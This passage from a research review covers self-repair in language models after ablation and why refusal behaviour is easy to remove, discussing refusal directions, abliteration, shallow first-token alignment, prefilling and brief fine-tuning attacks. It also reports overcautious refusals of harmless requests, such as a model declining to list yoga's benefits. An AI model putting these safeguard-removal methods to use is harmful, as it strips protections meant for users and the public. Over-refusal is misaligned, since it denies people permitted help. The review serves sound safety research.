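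Part of the difference comes from heads that suppress a name the model is already about to output, like the two that Wang and colleagues found opposing the name movers. In the smallest Pythia model, these heads normally reduce the margin by about 1.1 logits, and they reduce it less when the name is written less strongly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they reduce it by only about 0.2 logits, so weaker suppression can restore little of the margin. Suppression cannot explain all of the difference, because in the models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, almost all of the repair came from other attention heads.

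Large models still have backups, but these are spread across more heads. Holding the backups fixed made the damage worse at every model size, by 0.30 logits in the largest. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a single head supplied at least 90 per cent of the helpful response, while in the largest it took 34 heads to reach that share. Gupta and colleagues suggest that with so many heads reacting, some may cancel others out, but they have not tested this.

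The same trend appeared when they stored the retrieval heads' parameters at lower precision, as developers do to save memory. The share of the damage that reached the output rose, though not steadily, from 55 per cent in the smallest model to 91 per cent in the largest. These results cover only one task, and 12 billion parameters is still modest, but they make it unsafe to assume that a large model has the redundancy measured in a small one.

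### From one word to a whole answer

A model that solves a mathematics problem has to get many tokens right in a row. If damage lowers the chance of getting each token right from 99 to 97 per cent, the chance of getting 50 right in a row falls from 61 to 22 per cent. Self-repair that looks nearly complete on each token may therefore be far too weak to keep the whole answer correct.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some layers were dispensable, including early ones in Qwen and a few deep ones in Llama. Removing others made the models much worse at mathematics and programming, but their ability to summarise articles stayed mostly stable. Small errors building up as the model writes cannot fully explain these drops, because removing layers near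 the middle of Llama also made it worse at giving the first token of the answer to questions like "What is (7 + 5) − 6?".

Multiple-choice tests can also make the removed layers seem more redundant than they are. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and then trained the damaged models on answers written by the intact ones. Llama regained about 90 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, where it only has to rank a few given answers, but 63 per cent on tasks where it has to write the answer itself.

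Tests of single layers in bigger models are rare. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports one on Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers. Zeroing a layer before about layer 30 badly damaged the model's ability to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, while zeroing a later layer did much less damage. Some of the damage may come from the zeros themselves rather than from losing what the layer computes.

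The effect of removing attention heads depends on which heads are removed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. Zeroing the five most important for school mathematics problems cut performance on those problems by about 41 per cent and on plain arithmetic by 60 per cent, so any self-repair was too weak to preserve the skill. Performance on general tasks fell by about 1 per cent. Removing five random heads did far less harm. Replacing the important heads' outputs with averages did nearly as much harm as zeroing them, so the use of zeros does not explain the damage.

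*Compressed Sensing* found a skill that could be disabled by ablating five heads, but the behaviour of induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text, can be harder to disable. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 large removed only 3.6 per cent of the behaviour. Ablating the whole group of 184 related heads destroyed it, but that group is a quarter of the model's heads, and losing it also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Ablating random groups for comparison removed 20 to 24 per cent of the behaviour.

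A model can survive the loss of any single attention head without having a spare, because several heads may each contribute part of the same effect. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines how models answer questions about images when the picture conflicts with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5 per cent of those cases removing any one of the heads alone was not enough. Each head added a little to the same total, so the model could lose one and stay above the threshold for giving the same answer. In PaliGemma 3B, removing a single head was not enough in 35.3 per cent of cases, and one head accounted for 60 per cent of the group's effect.

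A model can also recover while writing an answer, which the single-token experiments would miss. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, left every component in place but added a direction for an irrelevant topic to the residual stream at each token. For instance, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while adding a direction for body positions. It began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, even though the direction was still being added. It successfully corrected itself in this way in 3.8 per cent of 4,877 responses. Four smaller models did so in under 1 per cent, though the experiment cannot separate the effects of size, design and training.

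This recovery depends partly on the text the model has already produced. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it also corrected itself, in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases. Telling a steered model to stop and return to the subject if it drifted raised the rate of successful corrections from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues point out that this tendency could weaken an attacker's attempt to steer a model towards harm or a developer's attempt to steer it away from it.

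## Why do other parts compensate?

A later component might compensate for an ablation because it is a backup that switches on when the earlier component fails. Or it might have been counteracting the earlier component all along, so that the ablation also stops the counteracting effect. The score recovers in both cases, but only a backup supplies a signal of its own. Recent evidence shows that the loss of this counteracting effect explains much of what looks like self-repair, though probably not all of it.

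### Backups and erasers

In the toy model from McGrath and colleagues, y = x + f, the term f can be either an eraser or a backup. An eraser always outputs −x, while a backup outputs 0 until x changes from its normal value u, then outputs u. In both cases, setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged.

When x is weakened instead of removed, the backup in the toy model overcompensates, because it outputs all of u even if half of x is still there. A more proportionate backup would output only what is missing, u − x. The table gives the value of f in each case.

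| | Intact (x = u) | Half strength (x = u/2) | Ablated (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser, f = −x | −u | −u/2 | 0 |
| Sudden backup | 0 | u | u |
| Gradual backup, f = u − x | 0 | u/2 | u |

In every row, f rises by u between the intact model and the ablated one, so we can't distinguish an eraser from a backup by the size of the rise. Testing at half strength identifies the sudden backup. The eraser and the gradual backup both follow straight lines with the same slope and differ only in level. Once x is gone, the eraser contributes nothing and the gradual backup contributes u.

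### Copy suppression

An early, well-understood case of opposition is an attention head in GPT-2 small that *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined in detail. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, this head lowers the word's logit. It is one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues had found to oppose the name movers.

In the Mary-and-John sentences, the name movers raise the logit for "Mary" and the suppression head lowers it. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head suppresses it less and the logit recovers part of its loss. No other component has taken over finding the name. Rushing and Nanda say that copy suppression partly explains the backup behaviour in this task.

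Suppression and backup can also occur in the same model. Gupta and colleagues removed ten name-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. By the tenth, copy suppression had almost vanished, while the net contribution of the backup heads had grown. They then left the retrieval heads working but blocked their output from reaching selected later heads directly. The suppression heads again suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly changed. So the suppression heads respond directly to the retrieval heads' output, while the backup heads seem to depend on some further change that reaches them through other components.

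### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that opposition is the general explanation for self-repair. To test this, they needed to weaken a component by a chosen amount, which ordinary ablation does not allow.

Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single fact, and asked each model to answer "True" or "False". They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, each on about 480 to 600 pairs that it judged correctly. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the right answer. They call these neurons the core.

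Suppose a core neuron outputs a on the statement in the prompt and a′ on its partner. With m as the midpoint between the two values, the researchers set the neuron to

m + λ(a − a′)/2,

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it sits halfway between the two values and no longer distinguishes true from false. At λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite answer.

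Any ablation of the neuron applies some dose, but the experimenter usually doesn't choose it. If a core neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version, the midpoint is 2. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, a dose of −2, which pushes it well past its value for the false statement instead of just removing the signal. Mean ablation gives a dose near λ = 0 on average, but when a and a′ are close, even a small error becomes a large dose, and in these experiments the dose reached 5.1 in size. Resample ablation with another statement from the same task may leave the signal almost unchanged or reverse it, depending on whether that statement is true. Some of the variation in earlier self-repair experiments may therefore come from differences in dose.

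### Counterweights and relays

The researchers then measured how much each later direction contributed to the right answer. They replaced its value with the one it took on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong answers fell. Most of these directions were the outputs of single neurons. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, the contribution E followed an approximately straight line:

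E = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the direction contributes at λ = 0, when the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. The direction is a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it opposes that signal.

A neuron in layer 23 of Llama shows how a counterweight can start to look like a backup. For this neuron, own is −0.015 and γ is −0.032. In the intact model it contributes −0.015 − 0.032 = −0.047, which is slightly against the right answer. At λ = 0 it still contributes −0.015. Its contribution reaches zero at λ = −0.47 and is +0.017 at λ = −1. By then the core is pushing towards the wrong answer, so the neuron helps the right answer by pushing against the core.

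Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for whole models, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "wrong".

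They fitted each line to three doses, then tested it on two doses in between. The typical error was 9 per cent of the direction's range. An error this small is hard to reconcile with a component that stays inactive until the core fails and then switches on. The line is still only an approximation. Straight segments between neighbouring measurements predicted the new points about four times better, by a measure of squared error, and the response levels off beyond λ = −1.

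Two further results suggest that the response is built into the model rather than created by the experiment. Directions whose input weights align more closely with the core's output tend to have steeper slopes, though the alignment doesn't show whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay. The four models also show the response before instruction tuning, so it arises in pretraining.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small, using the Mary-and-John task and two of the name movers as the core. Ten of the heads that earlier researchers had identified come late enough in the model to respond to the core. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.886, about seven times the next steepest. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third followed a curve because the core affected it largely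 through the copy-suppression head. When the researchers controlled that head as well, the curve became nearly straight.

### Does a counterweight hold a copy?

The straight lines are evidence against sudden backups, but an eraser and a gradual backup both produce lines with a negative slope. The two mechanisms differ in their contribution at λ = 0. The table gives this contribution for the counterweight that Ahmad and colleagues feature in each model and for one other Mistral neuron. The values are in logits and come from the fitted lines.

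| Neuron | Intact (λ = 1) | Signal removed (λ = 0) | Signal reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 23 | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gemma, layer 38 | −0.85 | −0.20 | 0.46 |
| Qwen, layer 27 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral, layer 31 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| Mistral, layer 24 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The four featured neurons still work against the right answer after the core's signal is removed, so none of them is a spare source of it. The score rises because they work against it less than before. The Mistral neuron in layer 24 also counts as a counterweight, because its slope is negative, but it behaves like a gradual backup. It contributes almost nothing to the right answer in the intact model and about 0.1 once the signal is removed. That is small compared with the model's whole preference for the right answer, but it shows that a counterweight can add support of its own.

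The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are a stronger example. Five of the seven heads that follow the law are backups, and Ahmad and colleagues conclude that when these heads seem to take over, a response already present in the intact model is being released. But Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers also move names in other kinds of text. So these heads can write a name themselves, even if the main name movers suppress them in the Mary-and-John sentences.

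The claim that self-repair has a single explanation goes further than the evidence. The main experiments cover one true-or-false task, measured at one token, and they do not rule out components that are unconnected to the core until it fails. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but they do show that a later component can appear to take over without having a copy of what was lost.

### Why the estimates for renormalisation differ

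The final rescaling step also contributes to self-repair. Rushing and Nanda put its contribution at around 30 per cent, while Ahmad and colleagues put it at no more than 4.5 per cent.

Ahmad and colleagues reason that if only the rescaling had changed, every later contribution would be multiplied by the same positive number. Contributions could then grow or shrink, but none could change from negative to positive, and several did. They measured the length of the stream in three of the four models, on 50 pairs each, and calculated for one counterweight per model how much of the response rescaling could explain. The 4.5 per cent comes from an extreme dose of −7. At λ = −1 the largest share was 0.6 per cent, and in about half the cases rescaling would have changed the contribution in the opposite direction from the observed response.

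The two estimates come from different kinds of experiment. Rushing and Nanda ablated attention heads on ordinary text and measured the effect of rescaling as a share of the head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with one that fits the opposite answer, and measured the effect of rescaling as a share of one later neuron's response. Such a swap doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream, and a large swap can increase it. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling matters when a component is deleted, so their low figure doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda's.

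### Neighbouring layers also oppose each other

Components often oppose each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two outputs point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

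In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5 per cent of the way through training, had appeared by 21 per cent, and kept strengthening.

The next layer corrects only some changes. Patrawala and colleagues examined the fifty directions along which a layer's output was strongest, which together account for just over 15 per cent of its variance. Along these, the next layer tended either to cancel a change completely or to strengthen it by about half. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that one layer writes features for several interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit. For example, at the digits "202"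 in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer might use the surrounding digits to remove the wrong ones.

To test whether the next layer responds to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues varied the strength of the earlier layer's output. The next layer opposed this output more when it was doubled and less when it was weakened, in a nearly linear way. When they removed the output completely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in early layers. A layer that only erased earlier output would have written nothing in that direction, so some of these layers also seem able to supply part of what is missing. The researchers caution that such a large change puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that other self-repair mechanisms may be responsible.

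GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern of neighbouring layers correcting each other. GPT-2 small still repairs itself in the Mary-and-John task, so self-repair does not require the pattern.

### Why would training produce self-repair?

A model never loses a layer in ordinary use, so being able to survive that loss seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues raise this puzzle, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

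The most obvious explanation is dropout, which disables random parts of a model during training and so favours spreading work across several parts. But the Chinchilla model repaired itself without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. It may still strengthen it. Testing that would require two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may also explain why GPT-2 and Phi lack correction between neighbouring layers, in which case it would discourage one kind of compensation.

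McGrath and colleagues conjecture another cause, which they call "natural dropout". Each training step changes all the parameters at once, and some steps may break a useful component. A network with a second way of doing that component's job would lose less performance, so training might favour backups even if the finished model never needed them. One test would be to see whether more disruptive training updates produce more self-repair.

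A related kind of robustness does not seem to require training on damaged examples. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small attention-only transformers on correct arithmetic sequences only, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The models still often gave the right next number when some earlier numbers were missing or wrong. Accuracy, averaged over the layers tested, also stayed close to normal when Garg and Beck disabled between four and all eight of the attention heads in a single layer.

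This result is limited evidence about self-repair for two reasons. An arithmetic sequence is itself redundant, so a model may recover by working out the rule from the undamaged numbers. Ordinary training updates could also have broken components in these models, so the result does not rule out natural dropout. Garg and Beck treat recovery from damaged input and recovery after ablation as separate problems. With further training on damaged sequences, the share of numbers they could corrupt before accuracy fell to 50 per cent rose from 40 to 90 per cent.

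Rushing and Nanda favour a third explanation, iterative inference, though they call it speculative. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer adjusts it to reduce the remaining error, so self-repair needs no special preparation for damage. If an early head has already written "Mary", later heads have little to add. If it hasn't, a later head can still use the information in the stream that a name is needed.

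Iterative inference can also explain why the same component both opposes a signal and completes it. Suppose the right strength for a signal is 1, and a later component closes half of any gap. If earlier layers have written 1.4, it subtracts 0.2. If they have written nothing, it adds 0.5. Its response falls in a straight line as the earlier signal grows, like a counterweight's, but it has its own source of the answer. A component that only subtracted half of the signal would add nothing once the signal was gone.

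The backup name movers fit this explanation. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the main name movers normally receive, the backups began to move names in the Mary-and-John task too. Rushing and Nanda also found heads that do less when their own output is fed back into their input, as if the task were already complete.

Other evidence counts against iterative inference. Other parts do not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads, or of the heads that pass along information about the previous token, although Rushing and Nanda describe this evidence as anecdotal. Some tasks also depend on several heads working in sequence, and later layers may not contain another copy of the whole sequence. Iterative inference is therefore most plausible for simple steps that many heads can perform, such as copying a name.

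Some self-repair may be a side effect of how the model normally works. If suppressing an overconfident prediction or deleting a wrong interpretation is useful in normal operation, training will produce components that do it. These components will then suppress less whenever a researcher removes what they were suppressing, even if robustness to damage never helped the model.

### A recovered score is weak evidence of a spare

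A safeguard can show self-repair without being redundant. Suppose several components together add 6 to a model's score for refusing, and a counterweight subtracts a third of whatever they add, leaving a score of 4. Removing half of those components has a direct effect of −3, but the score falls by only 2, so the network appears to repair a third of the damage. Removing all of them has a direct effect of −6, but the score falls by only 4. The network again appears to repair a third of the damage, even though the score is now zero and nothing is left to produce a refusal.

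A safeguard can also be redundant without self-repair. If two groups of components each add 3 to the score, and the model refuses whenever the score is at least 2, either group alone is enough. Removing one lowers the score by the full 3, because no other component compensates, but the model still refuses.

Similarly, a developer who is trying to remove a dangerous capability can't conclude from a partly recovered score that the capability has a hidden backup or will be impossible to remove. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether counterweights explain partial recovery after edits to refusals or to a model's knowledge. If they do, a developer could easily raise the capability's score by mistake. Suppose an edit leaves components that add 3 to the score and a counterweight that subtracts 1. The counterweight's output has changed since the edit, so the developer might take it for a backup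 and delete it too, which would raise the score from 2 to 3.

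## Why can a small edit remove a model's refusals?

Developers teach a language model to refuse after it has learned language, facts and skills from a huge amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates written examples that answer harmful requests with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it writes its own answers, and a reward pushes it towards the kind that people prefer. Both steps add a tendency to withhold some of what the model knows, but they don't have to delete any of it. In many models, that tendency depends on one direction in the residual stream. Suppressing this direction can disable most refusals while leaving the model's other abilities nearly intact.

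### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the internal activity of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. The models came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, a single direction in this activity largely controlled refusal. The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but far fewer once the researchers suppressed the direction. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be harmful.

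The edit did not use any examples of harmful answers, so any harmful information the models gave afterwards was already stored in them. The edit removed their tendency to refuse without removing their ability to answer.

Even in these models, removing the direction did not eliminate all refusals. After the edit, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model complied with 79.9 per cent of a second set of harmful requests without its standard opening instructions, but with only 22.6 per cent when they were included. The instructions made little difference for the Qwen model of the same size. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording of the instructions fully explains the gap.

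Many parts of a model can contribute to a single refusal direction. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) traced which parts of OLMo-3-7B write the refusal signal at the last position before the answer. The strongest attention head accounted for 11.7 per cent of the heads' measured contribution, the top ten for 45 per cent, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 per cent. Because the refusal signal is distributed across so many heads, a model like this might well still refuse after losing any one of them. But they all write to the same direction, which is a single point of failure because suppressing it blocks all their contributions at once.

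Activity at that last position, where they meet, also varied along the equivalent of only 8 to 15 dimensions in all four models that Reblitz-Richardson examined. That is less than half as many as at positions inside the request.

Refusal also seems to form late in training. In OLMo-3, the final refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the direction that separated the same kinds of request before safety training. The model's representation of moral content, by contrast, formed during pretraining, and later training rotated it once but preserved it. Suppressing the refusal direction barely changed how well the model judged whether an action was right or wrong.

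The same kind of edit cut refusals of harmful requests from 57.5 per cent to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100 per cent to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90 to 47.5 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. The edit also lowered Llama's accuracy at moral judgement from 75 to 60 per cent, while suppressing random directions of the same size had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson finds that OLMo's refusals respond mainly to a narrow signal that the request is harmful, whereas Llama's draw on broader moral content. Perhaps refusals that draw on more of the information a model has learned are harder to remove cleanly. But these models differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet varied this property alone.

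### Several directions can still fail together

Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with crime, answer an incomplete question or claim human experiences. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.

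When the researchers suppressed directions instead, suppressing one taken from a single kind of refusal often had little effect. In Gemma-2-9B, none of the 11 single-kind directions stopped more than about 14 per cent of refusals of harmful prompts, while a direction derived from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81 per cent. Joad and colleagues' explanation is that all the refusals share a core of internal features and also use specialised features for particular topics and styles. A direction taken from one category captures this core poorly compared with one taken from the mixture.

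Coalson and Hong found that suppressing one direction was enough to make four models fail open, despite the extra directions. In their tests, six kinds of jailbreak prompt also weakened activity along that direction, by up to 83 per cent, so it can be a common cause of failure even when nobody edits the model.

A model may use several directions to refuse and still lack functional redundancy, for at least two reasons. The directions may work in sequence, with one registering that a request is harmful and another turning this into a refusal, so that losing either prevents the refusal. Or they may contribute unequally to one total. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score reaches 4, and three directions add 4, 1 and 1. If it loses one of the small contributions, the score is still 5 and the model refuses. If it loses the large one, the other two add up to only 2 and the model complies.

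*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews work by Wollschläger and colleagues showing that two directions at right angles may still depend on each other, because changing one can alter what later layers write along the other. Young also points out that finding several directions doesn't prove that an edit has to remove several.

In some models, however, it apparently does. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) suppressed increasing numbers of directions in five Qwen models and counted how often they then gave harmful information on request. The table shows the percentages for Winninger's own method of finding the directions.

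| Model | Intact | One direction suppressed | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 77 | 75 | 96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

Suppressing a single direction disabled most refusals in Qwen2.5 and the smallest Qwen3 model, but not in the two largest. Choosing the direction in other ways worked no better on those two, and suppressing random directions had no effect on them. This conflicts with the simple 2024 account in which one direction controls refusal, although most of these models belong to one family.

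Qwen3 8B comes closest to showing real redundancy. Removing only the first direction mostly failed as an attack, and suppressing only the lesser directions was also much less effective than suppressing them all. Two pathways, each able to keep the model refusing without the other, would produce this pattern. But a second pathway should also be able to cause refusals, and the evidence for that is weak. Strengthening the second direction produced some refusals before the model's output became nonsense, and strengthening the third or fourth had almost no effect. The measure of attack success also counts a useless answer as a failed attack, so a low score can mean that the model refused or that the edit damaged its answers.

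Young compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that refusals were not uniformly harder to remove from the newer ones.

### Why training concentrates refusal

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes the concentration to the fact that refusals tend to begin with the same words. Each training step on a refusal raises the logit of the refusal's first token by moving the final vector towards that token's row in the output table and away from the rows of the tokens the model had been predicting. If every refusal begins with "I", training the model to refuse requests about poisons, burglary and fraud moves the final vector towards the same row each time.

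Stable rank measures this concentration. Put a set of vectors into a table, one per row. The table's singular values, s₁, s₂ and so on in descending order, measure how strongly the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The stable rank is

(s₁² + s₂² + …) / s₁².

It equals 1 when all the rows lie along one line and 8 when they spread equally over eight perpendicular directions.

The stable rank is simple to calculate for the first tokens of refusals. N refusals can be represented as a matrix with one row per refusal, which has a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 everywhere else. Each refusal has only one first token, so the columns are perpendicular and the squared singular values are the number of times each token occurs. These counts add up to N, so if the most common token occurs c times, the stable rank is N/c, or one divided by that token's share.

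If 80 refusals all begin the same way, the stable rank is 80/80 = 1. With eight openings used ten times each, it is 80/10 = 8. But if one of the eight begins half of the refusals, the stable rank falls to 80/40 = 2, so having many openings raises it little when one of them dominates.

This result describes the training examples rather than the model's internal representations, and the many layers in between could distort it. Labunets proves a limit on this distortion for an idealised network. If a layer stretches some directions at most κ times as much as others, it can change the stable rank by at most a factor of κ². For κ = 1.2, a stable rank of 8 stays between about 5.6 and 11.5 after one layer. Over ten such layers, the factor grows to 38 and the limit is too loose to be of much use, so the claim about real models rests on experiments.

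Labunets tested OLMo-2, a model with 1 billion parameters. On 60 harmful prompts at a time, the refusal-related changes in its activity had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. Small training steps towards a refusal's first token moved the model along its refusal direction, while steps towards compliant or random text moved it the other way. This links the refusal direction to the training that probably created it.

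The most direct test used 40 harmless chemistry questions. Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse them with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and stopped training each copy when it refused about 60 per cent of the time. The copies trained with more openings had a higher internal stable rank, and suppressing a single direction reduced their refusals less.

The evidence for this effect comes from one small model, a few dozen English prompts, and training that considered only the first token of each refusal. The mathematics covers training a model to imitate written refusals, but not reinforcement learning. Labunets left out attacks on several directions at once, which are the obvious response to such a defence. Labunets also doubts that varying how refusals open would be a complete defence.

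A higher stable rank can also occur without redundancy. Suppose eight groups of requests each trigger refusal through their own direction. Suppressing one direction then disables only that group's refusals. This is an improvement, but each request still has only one pathway to refusal, so an attacker interested in one topic needs to find only one direction. To show redundancy, researchers would have to find that the model still refuses the *same* request after they suppress the direction that usually triggers its refusal.

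### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Refusal is also concentrated in the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1 per cent of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Both phrases start with "I", so the first words of the 330 answers have a stable rank of no more than about 1.04.

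The opening words of a reply largely determine whether a model refuses. The base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6 per cent of the time. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. The base model had learned from ordinary text that a refusal rarely turns into help. Safety training can therefore produce refusals by changing only the first few tokens, and Qi and colleagues found that the predictions of safety-trained and base models differ most at those tokens.

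Neither form of training discourages the shortcut. People who write example refusals almost never begin by complying, so the model doesn't learn to refuse after it has started to comply. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model writes itself. Once these reliably open with a refusal, training can almost never penalise what follows a compliant opening.

The resulting safeguard fails quickly when something changes the first words of an answer. If an answer already contained the start of a harmful reply, the chance that the safety-trained models would continue it rose from near zero to over 50 per cent. Six steps of further training on 100 harmful examples had a similar effect, raising Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent and changing its predictions most at the start of the answer.

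These results fit well with Labunets's because both trace fragility to stereotyped openings, and because researchers usually look for the refusal direction in the vector from which the model predicts its first word.

A model may still recognise harmful text while it keeps writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of harmfulness grow stronger as a harmful answer gets longer. These signs are clearest when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and much fainter at the words of the answer itself. So the model does recognise the harm, but the link between recognising it and acting on it is shallow.

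Safety training can also affect tokens later in a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, with one that presents its training material in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total, and 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens. This gives the model more chances to stop an unsafe response. But if those chances all depend on one direction, suppressing it removes them all, so deeper training does not by itself create a second pathway to refusal.

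### Safety training that starts earlier

If refusal is fragile because developers add it at the end of training, building safety into pretraining might help. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested six versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, pretrained with different combinations of safety measures: filtering out unsafe text, rewriting it as educational or cautionary material, tagging harmful passages, and adding dialogues that contain refusals. The researchers applied the same single-direction edit to every version and counted how many of 50 harmful prompts each one refused.

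The version trained on filtered and rewritten text refused the most before the edit but lost many of its refusals afterwards. Adding either tags or refusal dialogues reduced the loss, and the version with all the measures lost the fewest refusals. A high refusal rate before the edit was therefore a poor predictor of how many refusals would remain.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach and that combining safety measures spreads safety more widely through the network. Their experiment doesn't establish the first claim, because none of the versions they tested had refusal dialogues as its only safety measure. The second is plausible, but a model's surviving one edit doesn't prove it, because the edit may have missed its target. The Qwen3 model they tested lost no refusals, whereas Winninger found that suppressing several directions disabled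 most refusals in Qwen3 8B.

### Which layers hold the training?

A direction shows where the refusal signal passes, but not which parameters safety training changed to produce it. To find the changed parameters, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (*Localizing Safety Alignment*, 2026) copied parameters from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They tested two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered.

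The largest test used one of the pairs and 100 harmful prompts. Copying the parameters of all the neurons (the MLPs) restored 61 refusals, while copying the attention parameters restored 8. Copying the neurons' parameters also made the model overcautious, and it refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts.

Zong and colleagues then copied the neurons in blocks of four layers. Layers 8 to 11 did best in this test, and the researchers' search for useful combinations picked them first in all six main runs, across both pairs of models. These results are the basis for placing refusal in the middle of the network, but layers 8 to 11 alone restored only 13 refusals. Adding layers 16 to 19, which had restored no more than 7 by themselves, restored another 16, for a total of 29. Six blocks restored 64, and adding the last block lowered the count to 61.

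These blocks depend on each other and sometimes interfere with each other. If they were interchangeable copies, any one of them should have restored most of the refusals. The contrast was sharper in the second pair, where all the neurons together restored 21 of 30 refusals on one set of prompts, but no single block restored more than 2. The experiment does not show what would happen if a safety-trained model lost one block, because its remaining layers would still have their own safety training.

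The finding about neurons and Reblitz-Richardson's finding could both hold within one model, although they come from different models and seem to conflict. Reblitz-Richardson found that in OLMo-3, neurons wrote only 38 per cent of the signal at the point of decision and attention heads wrote the rest. Attention heads in a base model can already carry information from the request to the answer. If safety training changes what neurons in the middle layers write into the residual stream, the same heads will carry different information, and copying only the heads' parameters will transfer very little.

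## Can training make refusal redundant?

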